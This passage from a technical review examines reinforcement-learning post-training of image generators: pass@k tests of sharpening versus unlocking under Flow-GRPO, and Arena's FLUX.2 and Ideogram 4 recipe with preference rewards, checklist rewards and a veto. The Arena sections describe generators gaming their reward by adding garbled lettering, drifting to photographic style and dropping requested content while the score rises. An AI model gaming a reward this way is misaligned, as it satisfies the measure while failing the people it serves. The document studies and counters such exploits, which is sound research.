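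Comparing a trained generator with the best of many images from the original also helps show what training achieves. Training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable if the best of eight original images is usually as good as one image from the trained generator, but it has added something if even a hundred original images are not enough. Zhang and Liu made this comparison in November 2026 for generators released by the Flow-GRPO team, and the result depended on the skill.

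### Counting successes over several attempts

Their measure is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ images for a prompt is correct. If $m$ of $n$ sampled images are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ images picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 0.06 and pass@8 is 0.44.

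Researchers had already used pass@$k$ to debate whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that trained models stay within the limits of the models they started from. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 maths problems that it had seemed to get right only after training. By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of tasks on which a model had no full successes in 128 attempts before training and solved everything afterwards.

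Zhang and Liu distinguish sharpening, where training makes common what the original generator could already draw, from unlocking, where it solves prompts that the original never solved in 32 attempts. They call a skill sharpened if 32 or fewer images from the original generator match one from the trained generator and pass@32 rises by at most 0.02. They call it unlocked if 32 images from the original don't match one from the trained generator, and mixed otherwise. The original generator may still be able to solve a prompt it failed 32 times, since that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 9%.

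### Four skills sharpen and one unlocks

The main test compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the version trained on GenEval with a KL penalty. Both models used the same 32 seeds to generate 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which was in the training set. An image counted as correct only if the detector found exactly the requested number of each object, with the right colours and positions. GenEval's own rule often accepts extra objects, so the scores here are lower than the official ones.

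| Skill | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@32 before | pass@32 after | Original images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | more than 128 |
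| Overall | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 31 |

On the first four skills, training made the generator succeed more often on prompts it could already solve. The original model had solved 347 of the 353 prompts within 32 attempts, which left only six for training to newly solve. The result shows that a few extra samples could have replaced training on these prompts, but not that training can't teach a generator anything new about counting or colour. The overall figure of 31 images is misleading because no skill's own figure is close to it.

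Position is the only skill where training solved prompts that the original generator could not solve with many samples. The original failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 position prompts, and the trained generator gets those 31 right 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu then drew 128 images from the original for every position prompt. Its pass@128, the share of prompts with at least one correct image, was 0.89, below the 0.94 that the trained generator reaches with a single image.

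The original generator's main problem with these 31 prompts was layout. It drew both objects in 28% of the 128 images but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. When asked for "a dog right of a tie", it tended to draw a dog wearing a tie. When the trained generator drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

Zhang and Liu put most weight on the finding that position prompts end up with about the same success rate wherever they started. Those with no successes in 32 original images reach 93%, and those with 9 to 16 reach 95%. For the other skills, the same two groups end at 31% and 93%. If training only made existing successes more frequent, position prompts with few successes should also have stayed behind.

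Colours of two objects gave a mixed result. After training, the model solved nine of the ten prompts that the original had never solved at least once, but their average success rate was only 24%. The "mixed" label depends on how strict the rule is, because the skill counts as sharpened under GenEval's own rule. Position counts as unlocked under both rules.

Results for text were also mixed. On 200 prompts, training the generator on lettering raised pass@1 from 0.19 to 0.64 and pass@32 from 0.79 to 0.97. The trained generator wrote 37 of the 42 strings that the original had never written correctly, and pass@32 rose most on long strings.

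### Replacing training with selection

Zhang and Liu estimated how much of the gain could have come from selection alone by crediting each prompt with the original generator's pass@8 or the trained generator's success rate, whichever was lower. Choosing among eight images recovers 90% of the gain on skills other than position but only 41% of the gain on position. Position accounts for 35% of the total improvement, so the overall recovery is 73%. With 32 images, selection recovers 97% of the gain on the other skills and 63% on position.

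These figures assume a perfect choice because the same detector picks the image and decides whether it is correct. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested a more realistic setup on the public Flow-GRPO generator, using 398 new prompts. A vision-language model chose among 16 images from the original generator, and people judged whether the chosen image was correct. The table shows the chosen image's lead in accuracy over a single image from the trained generator, in percentage points.

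| Who chose, and from how many original images | All prompts | No position requested | Position requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, 16 (first check) | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Vision-language model, 16 (second check) | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger vision-language model, 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The last row may slightly overstate how well selection does, because one person judged the original images for a prompt one after another. Still, every row shows the pattern that Zhang and Liu found with a detector. Selection does about as well as training, or better, when the prompt doesn't specify a position, and far worse when it does.

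The human labels also reveal a weakness in Zhang and Liu's design, which judges images only with the detector that supplied the training reward. On prompts with familiar objects, Bhatnagar found that GenEval's official code accepted 84% of the trained generator's correct images but only 70% of the correct images selected from the original generator, so it exaggerates the benefit of training. One of Zhang and Liu's examples shows how this can happen. The original generator draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the detector labels as a teddy bear and rejects, though many people would accept it. Bhatnagar found the largest bias on prompts about colour. On position prompts, human and automatic judgements showed similar gaps, so the evidence for unlocking is more reliable than the exact size of the gains on colour.

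Whether training or selection takes less computing time overall depends on how many images the developer expects to make. In Bhatnagar's tests, selecting from 16 images took 28.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image from the trained model. If training takes 2,000 processor-hours, as a maintainer of the Flow-GRPO code estimated, the time saved makes up for it after about 267,000 prompts.

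### How one training run can do both

Zhang and Liu explain sharpening by what happens within a group of images. Flow-GRPO's network controls only the mean of each sampling step, and the noise strength is fixed, so it can't search more widely when every image for a prompt fails. Training can only re-weight the images in the group. Because credit for position is all-or-nothing, a group without a correct arrangement can train the generator to draw both objects but not to place them correctly.

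Unlocking needs a lesson from other prompts, and the shared weights can carry it. After a small training step on prompt $c$, the log-probability of a sampling path $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau' \mid c')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J(c)$ is the training objective for prompt $c$. The change is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. If the original generator fails on many prompts because it pays little attention to words like "left of", successes on some of them should help with the others, including those that never had a success of their own.

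The purple bear fails for a different reason, which is how the generator interprets one phrase. Training on other prompts doesn't help, and the KL penalty discourages a change. A version trained without the penalty drew purple bears that the detector accepted, but all its images took on the same pale background. It also did worse than the original by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the version trained with the penalty.

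Some evidence supports the idea that lessons learned in training carry over between skills. The training set contained no single-object prompts, yet success on them rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Bhatnagar's results also suggest that training mainly changed layout. On 33 prompts with large gains, using the trained generator for the first 8 of 40 sampling steps and the original for the rest kept 89% of the improvement, while the reverse order kept 30%.

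Bhatnagar also tested whether training multiplied the odds of success by the same factor for every prompt, as ideal KL-penalised training would with a right-or-wrong reward. The average factor was about six, which would raise a prompt's success rate from 5% to only 24%. Prompts on which the original generator was weak gained more than a constant factor would predict. However, some abilities that seemed new were ones the original already had but rarely showed. Of 20 prompts that only the trained generator solved in up to 128 attempts, the original solved half when given 1,024 attempts.

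The explanation is partly untested because Zhang and Liu did not measure whether gradients from different prompts align. Position prompts also made up 41% of the training samples and had the most room to improve, so we can't tell from the released generator which of these conditions mattered most.

### Training with held-out objects

Zhang and Liu trained their own versions to see which of the two kinds of gain appears first. They used one processor and groups of eight images, with training prompts about 60 kinds of object and 20 other kinds held out. The first run covered all skills except single objects and used 14,000 images. It raised pass@1 from 0.51 to 0.56 on official prompts outside its training set, and from 0.46 to 0.53 on prompts about held-out objects. Nearly all of this gain was on prompts that the original model had already solved, so the early improvement was sharpening, and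 it carried over to new objects.

The second run trained only on position prompts. "Unsolved" in the table is the average success rate on prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts.

| Training images | Both objects practised: all prompts | Both practised: unsolved | Both objects held out: all prompts | Both held out: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
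| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

At first, both groups improved equally, and the generator barely improved on the unsolved prompts. It began solving those later, mainly when they involved practised objects. Holding out one of the two objects slowed this progress about as much as holding out both. The generator therefore didn't learn the meaning of "left of" all at once and apply it to every object. The wording of the training prompts mattered less. After 78,000 images, the generator did equally well on prompts about practised objects whether or not those exact prompts had appeared in training.

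A rising reward early in training is therefore weak evidence that a generator is learning a new skill. The gap between practised and held-out objects is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts fell in each group, but a second training run might give a different result. The groups were also small, with 13 unsolved prompts for practised objects and 17 for held-out objects.

The gap may close with more training. In Liu and colleagues' larger Flow-GRPO run, which also trained on 60 kinds of object, the position score on 20 unseen kinds rose from 0.26 to 0.84. That average doesn't separate out the prompts that the original model had never solved, but such a large rise would be difficult without progress on them.

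### Variety in the released generator

If training moves many seeds towards the same successful images, the images for each prompt should become less varied. Zhang and Liu measured variety as the average pairwise distance between DINOv2 features, using 200 prompts with eight images each. The distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after GenEval training, with a drop for every skill. It fell most for position prompts, from 0.39 to 0.22. Images for those prompts tended to show two separate objects on a plain background, in nearly the same layout for every seed.

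Some loss of diversity is desirable, because training removes failed images, which differ from one another. Images with a missing dog, two dogs or a dog wearing the tie all add to the diversity score. To exclude such failures, Zhang and Liu repeated the measurement on correct images alone, using the 127 prompts for which both generators had at least three correct images. Diversity still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the drop in failures explains little of the overall loss. Only seven position prompts qualified, too few for a firm result on that skill. Bhatnagar also found a fall in diversity among correct images using the Vendi score, which counted eight correct images as 2.61 distinct ones for the original generator and 2.19 for the trained one.

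The generator in these tests was trained with a KL penalty and still lost much of its variety, which shows that a penalty strong enough to preserve image quality can still allow a large loss of diversity. This doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, who wrote that the penalty "maintains diversity", because they were describing PickScore training and these tests followed GenEval training. The version without the penalty looked worse, with nearly identical compositions across seeds, but Zhang and Liu give no diversity score for it, so how much variety the penalty saved is unknown.

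Keeping the sampling steps random doesn't solve the problem either, because the network can learn to turn different noise into similar pictures. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that variety within groups fell as the reward rose, both with ordinary Flow-GRPO and with an added term that encourages randomness in the sampling steps.

### From object rules to perceptual rewards

Zhang and Liu studied one original generator and one training method. Bhatnagar found a similar split between position prompts and other prompts on FLUX, though only with automatic judges. The results may not extend to harder prompts. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, tested GenEval-trained generators on GenEval2, whose prompts combine more requirements. With one image per prompt, the released Flow-GRPO generator scored 0.235 and the original 0.180. With the best of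 32 images, both scored about 0.57, and with the best of 128, the original scored higher, at 0.685 to 0.666. The loss of rare successful layouts could explain this reversal.

Wang and Ying give a formula for how the trained generator's lead, $L_N$, changes with the number of images $N$:

$$L_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Here $u$ is an image's rank among all the images a generator might make for the prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $\Delta Q(u)$ is how much training raises the score at that rank. All ranks count equally when $N = 1$, but the best tenth of images gets 81% of the weight when $N = 16$. Training that improves typical images but not the best ones therefore loses its advantage as $N$ grows.

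Perceptual rewards may behave differently because preference scores have no ceiling, so training can raise them for every image, for instance by changing the style. If training raises the score at every rank by the same amount, the trained generator's lead is the same for any $N$. For generators trained on PickScore, Wang and Ying found that the lead in HPSv2 score barely changed up to 128 images.

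This lasting lead would look like unlocking by the test that Zhang and Liu applied to position, but it isn't clear what the generators have gained. Image quality has no correct answers to count, so pass@$k$ would need an arbitrary threshold for a good picture. The lead could also come from a style that both PickScore and HPSv2 overrate.

Selection is less prone to this problem because it can only choose among pictures that the original generator makes. Suppose 1% of those pictures have an oily look that the reward model always ranks first. Selecting from 16 images would pick an oily picture about 15% of the time, whereas training could eventually make every picture oily.

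## Training on millions of human votes: the Arena recipe for FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4

Arena Intelligence runs a public website where people type a prompt, see pictures from two unnamed generators and vote for the one they prefer. The company ranks generators by these votes. In October 2026, its researchers reported also using the votes to train two generators with downloadable weights, FLUX.2 [dev] from Black Forest Labs and Ideogram 4 from Ideogram. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines a preference reward with checklists of what each picture should and shouldn't contain. The method also cancels part of the reward when a picture shows a known exploit.

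### A preference model trained on 5 million votes

The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, the Arena team had about 5 million comparisons, roughly ten times as many as were used to train PickScore and five times as many as for HPSv3. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, to turn a prompt and an image into a Bradley-Terry score. During training, they slightly varied each image's colours and added faint pixel noise so the model would rely less on such details.

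Training FLUX.2 on this reward alone barely improved its pictures. For the main test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared pictures from the trained and original generators on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as half a win. The best version trained this way had a win rate of 0.507, where 0.5 means no difference. The reward kept rising during training, but the pictures gained generic decoration and lost content requested in the prompt.

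*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, had found the same conflict on a smaller generator. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its faithfulness to the prompt by about 14%.

### Checklists for missing and unwanted content

The Arena team measured faithfulness with a checklist for each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 training prompts into yes/no questions, about 18 per prompt. One prompt was for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its 16 questions included whether there were skulls, whether they were tiny and whether they were part of the mandala. Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions for each candidate, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers.

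Some questions depend on others. If a picture lacks only the skulls, the questions about their size and place automatically count as "no" too, so it earns 13/16, or 0.81. In Ban and colleagues' test of this method, the previous Qwen model agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. The Arena team did not have people check the questions.

A generator can also score well on such a checklist by adding content that the prompt didn't call for. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The team therefore added a separate checklist for unwanted content. It covers, for example, whether the background is plain when the prompt specifies that and whether the picture has no prominent objects that nobody requested.

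This checklist doesn't suit a prompt like "cat in red moccasins", which leaves the scene open, so the reward applies only to prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled as strict, about 31% of the training set. Two of the paper's authors labelled 400 prompts by hand, and their labels matched Gemini's on 89.5% of them. Restricting the reward this way raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642. When the team applied it to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail.

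### DiffusionNFT: learning from re-noised images

The team trained on these rewards with *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Unlike Flow-GRPO, it needs only the finished images, so the sampler can be deterministic and the program doesn't have to store the sampling steps.

The program blends each finished candidate with fresh noise, as in pre-training. Let $v$ be the correct velocity for this blend. DiffusionNFT moves the network's prediction towards $v$ for good candidates and away from it for bad ones.

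It first converts each candidate's group-relative advantage $A_i$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac12 + \frac12\,\text{clip}\Big(\frac{A_i}{A_{\max}}, -1, 1\Big)$$

The Arena team set $A_{\max}$ to 5 and used the batch's standard deviation to calculate $A_i$. An average candidate gets a weight of 0.5.

Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the prediction of the copy that generated the images, and $v_\theta$ that of the network in training. The method forms two mixtures of them and minimises a weighted loss:

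$$v^+ = v_{\text{old}} + \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\text{old}} - \beta(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

$$L = \tilde r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, not the weight of the KL penalty. Writing $u = v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}$ for the change in the prediction and $e = v - v_{\text{old}}$ for the old copy's error gives

$$L = \beta^2\|u\|^2 - 2\beta(2\tilde r - 1)\,u\cdot e + \|e\|^2$$

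For a single candidate, this is lowest when $u = (2\tilde r - 1)\,e/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the Arena team's setting, a candidate with an advantage of 5 would move the prediction all the way to $v$. One with an advantage of 1 would move it a fifth of the way, and one with an advantage of −1 would move it equally far in the opposite direction. An average candidate would leave it unchanged. The network learns an average of these changes over many candidates.

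When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for bad candidates, the reward collapsed almost at once. They update the old copy slowly, as a moving average of the trained weights, because replacing it after every iteration made training fast at first and then unstable.

*DiffusionART* (2026) argues that the method works well only if developers tune this moving average carefully. It traces the problem to a hidden force in the loss that the terms for good and bad candidates only partly cancel. The expanded formula suggests a possible source of this force. If the sampler takes few steps, its images don't quite match what the network has learned, so $e$ has an average part unrelated to the reward. The factors $2\tilde r - 1$ add up to roughly zero within a group, which cancels this part overall but not for every noisy image.

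Zheng and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, a common sampling technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.24 on GenEval, and DiffusionNFT raised this to 0.98 in about 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO, which used guidance, took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

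A fast optimiser can't make up for unsuitable rewards, however. Zheng and colleagues also trained a generator on five rewards, including PickScore, HPSv2.1 and GenEval, and it beat the original on all eight of their metrics. When the Arena team applied a similar recipe to FLUX.2, the trained model's win rate against the original was only 0.290.

### Combining the rewards and cancelling exploits

Like DanceGRPO, the recipe normalises each reward separately before adding them, but it uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. All the rewards have equal weights:

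$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{unwanted}}$$

where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others.

Ban and colleagues had already tested separate normalisation on the older FLUX.1, using each group's statistics instead of the batch's. Training on PickScore and faithfulness together raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, while training on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

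The bar over $z_{\text{pref}}$ marks the veto. After training a first version of FLUX.2, the Arena team examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it made pictures look like photographs even when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration. The team wrote a detector for each exploit, both using Qwen3.6-27B. The first checks the candidate alone for garbled lettering. The second checks for a drift towards photographs by comparing the candidate with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because a single image may not show whether the realism is excessive. This second check runs only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

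ArtifactReward adds points for clean images, whereas these detectors can only take points away:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - d\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt that isn't strict has these three candidates:

| Candidate | Exploit found | Preference | Preference after veto | Faithfulness | Total without veto | Total with veto |
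|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| B | no | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | yes | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Without the veto, training would reinforce A most strongly. With the veto, the group's average is 0.27, so A falls slightly below average and training reinforces only B. C's negative preference score is unchanged because the veto cancels only positive scores.

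The veto has no effect when all the candidates for a prompt have preference scores below zero, which can happen because zero is the average of the whole batch, not of the group. A garbled picture at −0.2 then still ranks above a clean one at −0.9. Normalising the preference score within each group would reduce this problem.

The team also tried adding the detectors' verdicts as another normalised reward, but this gave a win rate of only 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto. If 10% of images contain an exploit, each clean image gets 0.33 after normalisation and each image with an exploit gets −3. The generator could then gain a lot by making sure its images pass the detectors, for instance by leaving out all lettering, even if this made the pictures worse. The added reward had the same weight as the others, and a smaller weight might have done less harm.

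### Win rates on FLUX.2

The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2. Each recipe used either Arena's preference model or PickScore, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was an additional judge.

| Training | Arena model, Gemini judge | Arena model, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alone | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
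| Both, with unwanted content (first stage) | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| First-stage rewards with detectors | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

Training on preference and faithfulness together works much better than training on either alone. Faithfulness alone gave a win rate of 0.366, because the pictures lost detail and style. Adding the checklist for unwanted content improved the results in all four columns, though only very slightly in two.

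The detectors did not raise the overall win rate. The 95% intervals for the first-stage generator (0.617 to 0.666) and the one trained with detectors (0.609 to 0.660) overlap almost completely. But the two generators won for different reasons. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins with detectors and 3% without, and faithfulness accounted for 16% and 9%. The first-stage generator won more often on composition and style, so the detectors seem to have fixed some of the problems they targeted while making other qualities worse.

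This difference led the team to average the two generators. Each run had trained a set of LoRA weights, and the team added half of each set to the original network. The averaged generator did better than either one in all four columns, but under Gemini its interval (0.635 to 0.683) overlaps with theirs. It also won 56% of comparisons on prompts that only the first-stage generator had lost. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any other good generator would do better on prompts chosen for one generator's failures.

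Some of the benefit of averaging may come from undoing part of the training. Averaging halves any change that only one of the runs made, and Clark and colleagues found that shrinking LoRA weights after training limits overfitting to the reward. Testing each set of weights at half strength would show how much this matters. Averaging two versions from the same run gave 0.644, little better than the run's best version. But those versions probably share most of their changes, so averaging would shrink the changes less.

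### Do more votes help?

To test the value of more votes, the team repeated the first stage with versions of the preference model saved earlier in its training. The win rate was 0.537 after 10,000 votes, 0.607 after 100,000, 0.611 after 500,000 and 0.642 after all of them. It rose by 7 points between 10,000 and 100,000 votes and by 3 between 500,000 and the full set, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in each figure.

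PickScore, which was trained on about as many choices as the 500,000-vote version, gave a win rate of 0.581, 3 points lower. The Arena model was trained on newer images and has a much larger network, which may explain the gap.

The advantage of the Arena votes depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 preferred the generators trained with PickScore, both for the first stage (0.611 against 0.561) and for the averaged generators (0.623 against 0.572). The experiment that varied the number of votes used only Gemini as the judge, so it is unclear whether the same improvement would appear with GPT-5.4.

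The quality of the training prompts mattered too. The team's 10,000 prompts left out vague one-line requests, image-editing requests and non-English text. Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts lowered the win rate by 3.6 points. With only 1,000 filtered prompts and PickScore, the averaged generator still reached 0.615, close to the 0.626 from the full set.

### Choosing the best version on the test prompts

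The team saved five versions from each run, tested them all on the 1,000 validation prompts and reported the best result on those same prompts. This favours versions that did well by chance. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.3 points, so the best of five equally good versions would score about 1.5 points too high if their errors were independent. The bias is probably smaller than that because versions from one run resemble each other. It affects most recipes similarly, but it makes the 0.507 for preference alone even less impressive.

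The detectors may have had a further advantage. The first-stage generator clearly lost on 204 validation prompts, and the team examined 205 failures. If these were the same cases, the team designed the detectors partly around the test.

Results on 791 separate public prompts are more reliable because these prompts were not used to make these choices. The averaged generator had a win rate of 0.601. The first-stage generator and the one trained with detectors both had 0.563, and the one trained on preference and faithfulness had 0.556. The checklist for unwanted content therefore added less than 1 point, compared with 5 on the Arena prompts. The team suggests that the public prompts are simpler and test such constraints less. Each recipe had only one training run, so some of these differences may not repeat.

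### Live ratings on Arena

The team also entered the generators on Arena, where users compared them with other models without knowing which was which. FLUX.2 rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13, and Ideogram 4 from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $d$ points gives an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so the trained FLUX.2 should beat the original about 60% of the time, and the trained Ideogram 4 should beat its original about 53% of the time. If the uncertainties are independent, the gains are 69 ± 19 points for FLUX.2 and 20 ± 14 for Ideogram 4. Both are probably real, but the gain for Ideogram 4 could be very small. For comparison, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the company's previous version.

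FLUX.2's starting score is somewhat uncertain. In June, Arena (2026) listed a Black Forest Labs model with a non-commercial licence at 1150 ± 5. If this was FLUX.2 [dev], the gain over its public score would be about 52 points. The first-stage version of FLUX.2 scored 1190, so the live votes don't clearly show that the detectors and averaging helped.

The team trained Ideogram 4 with only the first-stage rewards because they saw no clear exploits in its pictures. Since training had damaged its lettering, they added a reward for reproducing the requested text. Even with this reward, training on preference alone gave a win rate of 0.266, while the full first stage reached 0.553. Ideogram 4 started with a higher rating than FLUX.2, so there may have been more room for training to make it worse.

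The trained Ideogram 4 outscored every open model on Arena's list of 4 September 2026. By 29 November, Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in its art category.

Arena supplied both the votes for training and the votes for the final rating. The preference model's votes ended in June, and the final ratings came from new votes on new pictures, so this isn't the same as testing on the training data. An exploit that scores well with the preference model but looks bad to people would lower the rating. However, both sets of votes came from the same site, so the generator could gain by learning tastes particular to Arena's users. Developers without access to the votes could not train for those tastes as directly.

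A generator's lead over another seems to depend on who votes and which prompts are used. On another public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, the original Ideogram 4 scored 1011, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 1010, but on Arena, Ideogram 4 was about 90 points ahead. Testing the trained generators on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard would show how well the gains carry over to other voters.

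A high Arena rating also doesn't guarantee that a model follows its prompt closely. Ban and colleagues tested 11 generators on 310 long Arena prompts with about 30 requirements each. Recraft V4, 29th on Arena's leaderboard, came fourth in this test, while HunyuanImage 3.0, 15th on Arena, came tenth.

### Reward training in Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image

Alibaba's reports on its Qwen-Image generators show how quickly practice has changed. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO for most of the reward training and GRPO for small refinements. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (June 2026), the main method is based on GRPO.

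That method uses separate rewards for matching the prompt, general appearance and portraits. The developers normalise each reward within the group and vary the weights by type of prompt. Before training, they generate a group of candidates for each prompt and drop the prompts whose best and worst candidates score nearly the same. They report no veto or exploit detectors. Instead, they train on only some of the 40 sampling steps, mostly early ones, because training on all 40 ruined the pictures within a few iterations.

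They also found that using guidance in both sampling and the training loss made the images collapse. Leaving it out of both raised the rewards, but the generator gradually lost its ability to reproduce artistic styles and celebrities' likenesses. Using guidance only in sampling avoided both problems. Zheng and colleagues' training without guidance may therefore have drawbacks that their metrics did not measure.

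Qwen-Image-2.0 rose from 1115 to 1193 on Arena, a gain similar to FLUX.2's. The developers trained one version for generation and another for editing, then taught a single network to imitate both, so the gain includes the effect of this imitation step. They support most of their design choices with sample images rather than measurements, which makes it hard to judge how much each choice contributed.

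*JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives much less detail about the generator its team built at the Chinese retailer JD. They used Flow-GRPO with one reward for appearance and another for matching the prompt, and say the combination improved both. They report benchmark results only for the finished generator, so the effect of the reward training is unknown.
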